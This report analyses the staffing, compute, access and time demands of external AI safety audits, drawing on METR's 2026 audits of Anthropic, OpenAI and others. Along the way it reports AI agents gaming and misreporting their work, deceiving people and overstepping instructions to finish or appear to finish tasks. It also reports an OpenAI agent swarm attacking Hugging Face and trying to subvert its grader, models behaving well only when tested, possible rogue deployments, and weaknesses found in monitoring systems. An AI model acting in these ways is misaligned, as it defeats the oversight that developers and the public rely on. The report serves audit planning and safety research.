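# Staffing and compute limits on continuing external audits of AI safety

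## What an external AI safety audit is and what it needs

An external AI safety audit is an outside check of an AI developer's safety claims and practices that uses non-public information. In this report, developers are the companies that train frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are the best known. An evaluator is any outside person or body that examines a developer's models or how the developer manages their risks. Most evaluators are small, and most of their work so far has been single exercises lasting days or weeks. An audit programme is a series of audits with a set scope, frequency, staff and budget.

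The case for external audits starts with a conflict of interest, since a developer decides whether its models are safe enough to release but also wants to release them quickly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publishing more information would not resolve this conflict, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They compare AI auditors to financial auditors, who read a company's private records and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on.

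The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, accepts much of this. It says outside assessors can confirm a developer's results, test the same claims by other methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. But it leaves the timing and depth of the work largely to developers, while Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and widen the scope when they find something. This difference affects staffing, because an evaluator that does not control its schedule will struggle to plan its staff.

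### From testing a model to auditing a company

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The evaluator gives the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyses the responses. In November 2024, for example, the American and British AI safety institutes published their first joint pre-release evaluation, of an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the model completed 90% of the non-expert cybersecurity tasks and 36% of the apprentice-level ones. The testers also used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, to get answers that its safeguards should have blocked.

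Results like these describe one model under one set of conditions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very hard to know how much such results reveal outside the test settings. A score on a cybersecurity task also doesn't show whether the developer monitors its own systems or acts on warnings from its staff.

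Some developers publish risk reports explaining why they believe the risk from their models is low, and an external reviewer checks whether the evidence supports that conclusion. In May 2026, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a Berkeley nonprofit, reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report on AI automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found that the report did not adequately establish it. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample, and its summary counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR's agreement rested partly on evidence from outside the report, including its own evaluations of the model. So a review that appears to require only a few days of reading may depend on months of earlier testing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),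 published in November, covers the August edition of the same report.

Anthropic gave METR non-public material for these reviews, which makes them external audits of a narrow kind. An audit of a whole company covers much more. Within such an audit, Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which they extend from models to the organisations that run them. They want auditors to examine computing hardware and governance as well as software, since a model can do harm inside a company even if the company never releases it. The clearest example is the pilot exercise in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risks from AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

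All of these produce a finding with a date on it. Developers change their models, the software around them and their internal rules all the time, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Continuous auditing is their answer, and it has three parts:

- periodic deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture;
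- reviews that an event sets off, such as a new release or a serious incident;
- automated monitoring of things that change fast, such as the behaviour of a model that customers can reach.

An automated monitor might send the same few hundred dangerous requests to a model every night and alert the evaluator when the refusals change. Repeating a company audit every year would count as a programme, but outsiders might not notice a change during the eleven months between audits. The nearest existing example of continuous auditing is at Anthropic, where six METR employees have had nearly the same access as the company's own risk staff since October 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

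Audits also differ in how much the auditor relies on the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest matches the best current practice, in which the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the next level, the auditor sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements. The top level would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues judge the top two levels not yet feasible. Each higher level takes more work because the auditor directly checks what it would otherwise have assumed.

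### Who the evaluators are

The field is small. Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy nonprofit Fathom, put it to NPR at a few dozen organisations worldwide.

Nonprofits do much of the best-known work. METR focuses on what AI systems can do without supervision, and SecureBio on what they know about biology. CNBC (2026) names METR, Apollo Research and Transluce among the few small groups whose support Anthropic and OpenAI now seek. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the leading developers employ thousands.

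Commercial firms range from start-ups to the arms of very large consultancies. Vals AI, which builds tests of how models perform on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026, CNBC reports. Anthropic has hired Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. A firm with investors or a large parent can probably hire faster than a charity can, but its client may be the company it examines.

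Governments run their own institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 the US government announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their new models before release (The Star, *US to assess new AI models before their release*, 2026). Several American states are preparing for independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that a government would license or recognise to check developers against safety criteria.

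Few of these bodies could audit a whole company alone. A biologist who can judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen has no particular skill in reading security logs. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest subcontracting and consortia, which widen the range of skills but take more work to coordinate.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Short tests before release were already losing some of their value at the start of the year. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that in February the International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that models increasingly detect when they are being studied. A model that detects a test may behave well only during that test. Testing itself also caused harm. In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face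 unprompted and tried to break into the system that graded them. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR's *Featured Research* lists the resulting report under 26 August. Anthropic disclosed similar but less severe incidents of its own.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) by calling on every frontier developer to give a continuing role to a team of embedded evaluators (outsiders who work inside the company with access close to an employee's). He committed Anthropic to doing so, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would follow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. On 29 September executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House accord that calls for "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess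 whether a company's safeguards work. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*), and it names no common auditor and no single method of testing (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). By November Amodei was proposing to write auditing and embedded evaluators into law (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Demand for outside auditors had thus grown within weeks, in a field whose best-known organisation had a small staff.

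### People, compute, access and time

Every audit consumes four things: people, compute, access and time.

The usual measure of labour is the person-week, one person working full time for one week. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff just over eleven weeks. That comes to roughly 28 person-weeks. The unit is useful for budgeting, but it doesn't show how quickly an audit can be done. Twenty-eight people could not have done the same work in one week, because newcomers need time to learn how a company keeps its data and interviews have to wait until the relevant staff are free.

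Compute is the processing power that runs the models and the tests. Developers measure and charge for the use of a model in tokens, the units of text, often a word or part of a word, that it reads and writes. An evaluator can use a great many tokens when it gives an agent a long task and repeats it many times to separate skill from luck. Developers often supply these tokens free. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges tokens from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and states that METR takes no payment for the work. Developers also set rate limits, which cap how many requests or tokens a user may send in a given time, and these can slow an evaluation even when the tokens are free.

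Access is how much an evaluator may see and do. At the lowest level, the evaluator can query the model much as a customer would. Higher levels add the model's written reasoning and inner workings, the developer's internal documents, and interviews with its staff. They also take up the developer's time, because its staff have to find the documents and answer questions.

An external audit needs enough time in its assessment window, the period when the evaluator has access to the model, data or staff it examines. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to evaluate its Astra model, but SecureBio ended up with four (six calendar days).

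A hypothetical example shows how the four inputs affect one another. Suppose an evaluation consists of 1,000 agent runs of two million tokens each, or two billion tokens in total, and the evaluators read the record of every tenth run. Each record takes one hour to read if they see only the agent's actions and answers, and two hours if the developer also lets them see the model's full reasoning. Reading the 100 records therefore takes 100 hours without the reasoning and 200 hours with it, or 2.5 and 5 person-weeks of 40 hours.

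| What the evaluation needs | 20 business days (26 calendar days) | 4 business days (6 calendar days) |
|---|---|---|
| Model speed, in tokens per minute | about 53,000 | about 231,000 |
| Readers, for actions and answers only | 1 | 4 |
| Readers, with the model's full reasoning | 2 | 7 |

The shorter window requires more than four times the model speed and about four times as many readers, and better access increases the number of readers further. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the model runs day and night without a fault and that the first records are ready to read on the first morning. In four days, one reader would finish 32 of the 100 records, or 16 with the reasoning included. The obvious solution is to test less, and SecureBio did reduce the scope of its Astra assessment.

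More access is still worth having, but it gives evaluators more material to review. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote after METR's November assessment that reviewers form a clearer picture the more they can see, in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. "Employee-level access means employee-level volume," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected METR's six embedded staff to spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal reviews, training records and incident reports. This was a forecast, made the day after Anthropic announced the arrangement and based on his experience of security audits elsewhere. He did not mention that evaluators can use a model to sift some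 of the material, using compute to save labour. METR used most of its free tokens in the November assessment for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny. Somebody must then check the model's work, which matters even more when the audit is of similar models.

Staffing limits also affect government evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate frontier models before release, but developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. If CAISI had too few staff to finish on time, developers could release models without a completed evaluation.

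However, hiring cannot fix every shortage. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK institute had the expertise to test the model's safeguards but could not properly test their final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Extra staff would have helped only if they had also had access to the finished system and enough time to test it.

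## What recent short audits used and produced

The external audits of 2026 whose team size is public each took the equivalent of one to three people. METR, a nonprofit, carried out nearly all of the audits that have a detailed public account, so they are better evidence about METR's methods than about the field. The table compares the audits with four exercises that mainly tested models, usually through an API, the interface software uses to send requests to a model. A dash marks a detail missing from the public summaries and press accounts, though a full report may contain it.

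| Evaluator and developer | Dates | People | Access | Compute source | Output | Publication terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK institutes; Anthropic | Published November 2024 | – | Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release | – | Joint report | – |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, on each other | Summer 2025; published August 2025 | – | Released models through an API, some safeguards relaxed | – | One report from each | Each published its own findings |
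| METR; Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | 16 February–16 March 2026; published 19 May | – | Best internal models with their reasoning; non-public information | Developers | Private report for each company, one public report | Redaction and silent exit; no approval right |
| METR; OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Published 26 June 2026 | – | Two versions of the model and its raw reasoning, through an API | – | Public post | OpenAI's approval required |
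| METR and Redwood; OpenAI (agent monitoring) | 21 July–11 August 2026; published 22 October | 2 | Code, settings, documents, about 12 interviews | – | 61-page private report, public summary | Redaction, which the evaluators could not disclose |
| METR; OpenAI (Hugging Face attack) | Published 26 August 2026 | 2 employees, 1 contractor | Evidence of the agents' behaviour and reasoning | – | Public report | Redaction |
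| METR; Anthropic (Claude Opus 5.5) | 10 business days (reported); published 22 September 2026 | – | API | – | Evaluation report | – |
| METR; Anthropic (speed of research) | 12 August–29 October 2026; published 5 November | About 2.5 full-time | Internal data, about 15 interviews | Free tokens from Anthropic | Two public reports | Redaction, which METR could disclose |

The compute column has the most missing entries. METR's summaries do not include the number of free tokens it used, so readers cannot work out from them what repeating the work would cost.

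### Four companies at once

In a pilot in February and March 2026, METR examined whether AI agents working inside four competing companies could start a "rogue deployment", its term for a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their written reasoning, and shared non-public information on how it used and monitored AI. METR then prepared a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public information METR could include in its public report.

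Much of the work was ordinary testing. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the evaluators used four of METR's own benchmarks, two others, and eight open-ended challenges, including one on how to mimic sunlight. Agents completed software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but they did much worse at strategic judgement and stealth. An outsider with a good budget could have learned some of this by testing commercially available models.

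The private material mattered more when METR asked whether agents might attempt harm and whether anyone would stop them. The companies told METR about unpublished incidents and described their monitoring. They also said they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible, which affects whether a monitor can trust that reasoning. METR combined this information with cases of cheating in its own tests and found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish, or to appear to finish. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious steps to gain lasting power. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust.

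METR had better evidence about Anthropic than about the other three companies. In a separate exercise, one of its researchers had spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's agents, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). An Anthropic employee had initiated the exercise, and METR used the findings in the pilot. A similar exercise at Google or Meta might have changed METR's overall assessment in either direction.

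The pilot's terms were more favourable to METR than those of earlier work. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they had a contractual right to redact information before publication. METR noted a redaction only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It sent participants a draft one week before the planned publication date as notice, without asking for approval, and made minor edits in response to comments.

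Any company could also have left the pilot silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. The four named companies stayed, but readers would not know if a fifth had started and withdrawn. A company could have withdrawn to keep an alarming private report from the public. The option to leave silently probably made it easier to recruit four competitors to an untried process. It would be harder to justify in a programme meant to hold companies to account, and METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide "robust accountability".

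METR acknowledged that these relationships affected its judgement. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. A reader commenting on METR's summary concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That is a fair description of a voluntary exercise, but a company could not withdraw once it had approved its information, and it could not veto METR's conclusions.

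The window lasted four weeks, but publication came 92 days after it opened. Analysis, private reports and negotiation over disclosure presumably filled most of the remaining time. An evaluator that budgets only for the window will underestimate how long the audit will occupy its staff.

### Two investigations at OpenAI

Over the summer METR worked on two much narrower questions at OpenAI. One was about the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents for misbehaviour. METR and Redwood each sent one employee for three weeks, which is six person-weeks in total, not counting any later writing. According to *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), the two could see the internal codebase, the monitors' prompts and settings, and internal documentation. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They mainly aimed to estimate how much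 of the agents' work the system covered and to find out whether agents could in principle disable or subvert it.

The researchers found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, as METR's researcher had at Anthropic earlier in the year. OpenAI has said it patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. A recheck should take less labour than the original search because the evaluators would know where to look. But they would need the same access again, and the system would be different, since OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked.

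OpenAI controlled the conditions closely. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, the researchers were accompanied on site at all times and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They agreed to publish only a broad summary, which appeared 72 days after the exercise ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose any redactions, so readers cannot tell how much is missing.

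The audit's purpose helps explain these terms. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) notes that METR presented the work as a pilot of deep access, with no aim of full public transparency about the monitoring. OpenAI's engineers received 61 pages they could act on, which made the exercise a cheap and useful security review for them. It also showed the public that outsiders could gain this level of access to a developer and find things its own staff had apparently missed.

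For the Hugging Face investigation, two employees and a contractor studied what OpenAI's agents had done in the July attack. METR published the result about six weeks later, reporting that roughly 700 of about 1,200 agents had taken part and that their actions seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the system grading them worked.

OpenAI had the right to redact this report too. Critics objected to calling such a report independent when the company could edit the text and controlled the evaluator's future access and free tokens. The objection is strongest for anything reassuring in the report and weaker for the count of participating agents, which OpenAI allowed to be published even though it embarrassed the company.

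An investigation like this is also hard to staff because nobody can schedule it in advance. The two METR employees had to be available within weeks of the attack, in the same summer as the monitoring exercise. An organisation whose staff were all committed to planned audits would have had to delay an audit or decline the investigation.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR began its longest exercise on 12 August, the day after the monitoring exercise at OpenAI ended. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development. If AI systems greatly speed up the development of their successors, dangerous capabilities could appear with little warning.

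Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote, in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, that the company and METR had started the process earlier in the year, so the preparation took longer than the dates suggest. The METR team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. The pair at OpenAI had less than a third of the time but could read the company's code.

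METR's headline estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on tasks where success is easy to define. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number. Since October 2025, that number has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

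The interval understates the uncertainty, because the estimate also depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative methods gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier rate. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

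METR was even less sure about the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Some of the evidence came from informal polls and interviews with staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR had criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey, and described these answers as hard to interpret.

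Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was studying.

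His argument is plausible, and it would apply to almost any audit of research speed, because evidence that explains an acceleration more directly is also more useful to a competitor. METR's terms with Anthropic offered a partial remedy that it had lacked at OpenAI. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so the public knows roughly what it is taking on trust, though METR conceded that people must rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

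Anthropic also narrowed the scope midway. It dropped METR's planned check of how the company divided its compute between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. This shows that the audited company could remove a question after work had begun, though it is not evidence that the answer was unflattering. Anyone planning a longer programme would want to settle beforehand whether the company can do this.

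One member of the small team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without a conflict of interest review that person's work. A large audit firm could have replaced the person, but that is harder for a small team.

Some of the evidence favours longer audits. METR reported that its understanding of several possible bottlenecks changed more than once as it received more detailed information, and that it remained unsure of its current view. If the study had stopped after three weeks, METR might have published a view it later abandoned. After eleven weeks, the team still disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

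The same study also produced a review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. For this review, METR had a private version of the Risk Report as well as the data from the wider study.

### Tests of single models

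METR published its test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, while its other team was still working with Anthropic's data. METR reportedly had API access for 10 business days, half the usual minimum under the AEF-1 standard. It lists the test as a partnership with Anthropic.

The June test of GPT-5.6 Sol went somewhat further. OpenAI provided the finished model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without its usual restrictions), the raw reasoning and a setup guide for outside assessors. METR (2026) also received updated answers to key claims from the questionnaire that OpenAI had completed for the pilot. The test therefore partly updated the earlier company-level work with very little labour. However, the new answers came from OpenAI, and an API test could confirm few of them.

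OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's post, although METR had published a report on the same company barely five weeks earlier without needing approval. At least at OpenAI, a concession in one contract did not carry over to the next. An evaluator without a standing agreement has to negotiate each time, which takes up staff who might otherwise be testing.

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's released models with their own internal safety tests, an arrangement that largely avoids the shortage of evaluators. Both relaxed some API safeguards for the tests, and both published their findings that August. Developers have expert staff and plenty of compute, and OpenAI's researchers know what to look for in a competitor's model. But the two companies compete for the same customers, and each depends on the other's goodwill for further access.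 By the time the results appeared, OpenAI had released GPT-5, which Anthropic had not tested.

The American and British institutes' joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 showed that two governments could combine their specialists on one unreleased model. The institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 the following month. Neither test covered how the developer managed its risks internally.

### How long the findings last

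A short audit can prove that a monitoring system had a weakness on a particular day, or that a model could complete a particular task, because one working example is enough. Showing that no serious weakness exists requires much wider coverage, and the result goes out of date sooner. Newer models are usually more capable than older ones, so a finding that a model can do something will often hold for its successors, but the next release may be able to do things its predecessor could not.

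In the reassuring half of the pilot's conclusion, METR judged that agents in February and March could not make a rogue deployment highly robust. It warned in the same report that it expected this to change substantially in the coming months. By the time people read the conclusion, the models it described were at least two months old.

Anthropic's models of 15 July were already 113 days old when METR published its view that their risks were low. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic completed training runs for two more internal models between August and October. METR's finding is still useful as a test of whether the company's warning threshold works, but it can't show whether the newest model is safe to use inside the company.

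Findings about the past stay valid longer. If Anthropic's rate of progress did roughly double between October 2025 and October 2026, later models won't change that finding, although better data might. A trend can also help a reader judge how soon the next audit is due. Suppose an evaluator wants to repeat its audit after a fixed amount of progress, which used to take twelve months. If progress becomes twice as fast, the evaluator should return after six months, which doubles the annual work even if each audit takes no longer.

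Changes to a document can also require another review. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then reviewed a revised version that it received on 3 March, although the model had not changed. METR said it would update its opinion again if the final public text differed in ways that mattered.

A finding can remain useful after new models are released if it defines in advance which of them it covers. In its pilot sabotage report of summer 2025, which METR (2025) reviewed, Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low and that the same assessment applied to future models within a specified scope. This could save a good deal of work when a new model is only slightly different. But someone has to check that the new model falls within the scope, and if only the developer does so, outsiders are again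 relying on its word.

Safeguards need a similar rule. METR and Redwood's findings on OpenAI's monitoring system apply only to the version that existed on or before 21 July. A continuing programme could require the developer to report changes to the monitored traffic, the monitors' settings or the rules for handling alerts. The evaluator could then recheck the affected part and leave the rest until the next full review. No published exercise has tried this.

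### What has been repeated

Tests of single models have the longest history. METR lists twelve reports on such tests made in partnership with a developer since March 2023. Nine covered OpenAI models and five covered Anthropic models, with two reports covering both. None covered a model from Google or Meta. The reports appear at irregular intervals. METR lists none between those on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, although OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in between.

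In 2025 METR published six such tests and two reviews of developers' own work. Between January and early November 2026 it published two tests and eight reviews, investigations or company-level assessments. These counts are crude, since a review of one document may take far less work than the four-company pilot. The shift away from tests fits METR's view that assessing a company periodically is more promising than assessing each model at release, and may also reflect a choice about where to put a small staff.

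METR's series of reviews at Anthropic comes closest to a repeated audit. METR reviewed the company's summer 2025 sabotage report in October 2025, the Opus 4.6 report in March 2026, and the automated-research section of two successive Risk Reports in May and November. The last two reviews are the best to compare because they cover the same section. In May, METR objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI might accelerate research before automating it fully. Three months later, it began measuring that acceleration with Anthropic's own data. Repeating the review let METR follow up on its earlier criticism.

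METR ran three-week tests of agent monitoring at Anthropic and, within a few months, at OpenAI. It has not published a report of a return visit to either company. A return visit would show whether the fixes worked and whether newer agents had found ways around them, which a first visit to another company can't do.

Repeated assessments across several companies have made less progress. In November 2025 METR (2025) proposed regular assessments of each developer, to be combined into reports on the whole industry. The pilot was the first of these, and in May METR tentatively planned a similar process for late 2026. METR now lists a further risk assessment exercise for August to October 2026, but this appears to be the study at Anthropic rather than a second industry-wide round. The dates match, and The Indian Express confirms that the study covered only that company.

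The process also differed. The pilot covered what agents at four companies could do, whether they might do it and whether anyone would stop them, while the autumn study covered how fast research was going at one company. In October METR proposed a standard approach with separate methods for assessing the alignment of a developer's agents, the controls on them and the acceleration of research. The Anthropic study covers research acceleration in far more depth than the pilot did, but it does not update the pilot's conclusion about rogue deployments, even for Anthropic.

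A second multi-company round could still follow. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, for a first phase of embedded evaluations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. METR already has six staff at Anthropic, so it will soon have people inside two of the pilot's four companies. Neither Google nor Meta has taken part in any exercise METR has published since the pilot.

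## Estimating and finding the people

An evaluator planning a continuing programme has to know roughly how many people it needs before promising anything to a developer or funder. The number depends mainly on what each audit covers and how often the evaluator repeats it.

### Audits by release and audits by the calendar

Some audits are timed to releases. The evaluator starts when a new model is nearly ready and must finish before the launch for the findings to affect it. METR's September test of Claude Opus 5.5 was one of these. METR (2026) used five tasks, including a constrained version of an AI research competition, to judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic. It also asked whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR called the evaluation preliminary and did not try to assess the model's alignment (how well its goals and behaviour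 match what its developer intended) or verify that Anthropic was complying with its own policies.

That same month, another METR team was studying almost the same question using internal data and interviews from Anthropic. The test took ten business days of access and the study took eleven weeks, so a planner cannot estimate the labour from the question alone.

Periodic audits of a company run on a set schedule and usually have a wider scope. Brundage and colleagues prefer to audit the whole company to avoid what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. A developer may control its best-known model well while an internal version with broader permissions is much riskier. Or the public API may be secure while the servers that hold the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are exposed. A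 thief who copied the weights could run the model without its public safeguards. An auditor who tested only the released model would miss both problems.

Release tests are also hard to staff because launches aren't evenly spaced. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models came out roughly every 110 days. If five developers each released models at that pace, and each release test took three people two weeks, the evaluator would face about 17 tests a year, or 100 person-weeks of work. But two launches in the same fortnight would need six people at once, and those six would need other work for much of the year. The estimate dates from 2024, and releases now seem more frequent. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and METR published its test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

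An evaluator can book periodic audits months ahead and send the same people to one developer after another, but these audits may miss models released between visits.

The continuous auditing that Brundage and colleagues propose combines both kinds. Auditors would review governance and security only once or twice a year because these change slowly. Gomez and colleagues reach a similar view about internal audit, the company function that checks controls and reports to the board. They rate model tests as costly and the quickest to go out of date. Governance reviews are cheaper and stay valid longest because companies seldom change their lines of authority. A small staff would therefore get more from a yearly governance review and frequent model tests than from repeating everything on one schedule.

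The right interval may also differ between developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress at Anthropic over the next twelve months, though METR had little confidence in that conclusion. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI used a measure similar to METR's main one and found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. If both findings are right, an evaluator might visit Anthropic more often than OpenAI. But OpenAI was measuring itself, and an outsider should check its figure before anyone uses it to justify fewer visits.

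### What each assurance level demands of staff

The labour each visit takes depends on how confident the auditors must be in their conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), which differ in how long the audit takes, what evidence auditors collect and who may do the work. The costs in the table are loose estimates that Brundage and colleagues describe as very uncertain.

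| Level | Duration | Main work | Who does it | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks | Test one system through an API, read selected documents, interview key staff | One organisation or a small team | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Repeat a sample of the developer's own tests, read decision records, interview staff across departments | One or more accredited organisations, perhaps with specialist subcontractors | $1 million or more |
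| AAL-3, high | Several years | Monitor models and compute automatically, review major decisions as they happen | Several accredited auditors, with an oversight body that can inspect their work | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Inspect hardware, training data and sites on the assumption that the company may be deceiving the auditors | Separate teams with no shared dependencies, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

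A typical AAL-1 conclusion would be that three weeks of API testing produced no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. A few skilled model testers can do an audit at this level. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits.

AAL-2 needs a different mix of people, because the auditors have to find out whether the developer follows its own rules. If a developer's policy requires a safety committee to approve each release, an AAL-1 auditor might only read the policy, while an AAL-2 auditor would look for the record of the decision, ask the people involved what happened, and rerun some of the tests the committee relied on. This takes skilled interviewers as well as engineers, and a lead auditor who coordinates them and takes responsibility for the result. METR's eleven-week study at Anthropic was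 nearly long enough and included interviews, but it covered a single question, so it was at most part of an AAL-2 audit.

An AAL-3 audit has no natural end, so its core staff cannot move on to the next developer. They follow training runs, releases and exceptions to safety rules as the developer decides on them, while subcontractors join and leave. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 audits might become feasible in early 2027 if significant investment began soon. An evaluator aiming for that date would have to recruit well before it had an AAL-3 audit to do.

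AAL-4 adds separate teams that independently check the same things, and inspectors who arrive unannounced. Some inspectors may need security clearances. Duplicate checks are especially hard to staff in a field with so few qualified people, which is a good reason to reserve AAL-4 for very high stakes. Brundage and colleagues give the example of verifying that the United States and China are keeping to shared safety standards.

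The cost estimates also allow a rough guess at the labour. If the whole budget goes on staff, at an assumed $10,000 per person-week including overheads, an AAL-1 budget would pay for 30 to 60 person-weeks and an AAL-2 budget for at least 100. Any spending on compute or secure equipment would leave less for staff. METR's Anthropic study used four people, not all full-time, who did the work of about two and a half full-time staff, or about 28 person-weeks over the eleven weeks.

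### A formula for the headcount

An evaluator can turn these choices into a number of staff with a simple formula:

**staff = developers × workstreams × person-weeks per workstream × cycles a year ÷ audit weeks per person a year, plus a margin for reporting and follow-up**

A workstream here is one area of the audit, such as dangerous capabilities, security or governance, with its own specialists. A cycle is one complete round of audits.

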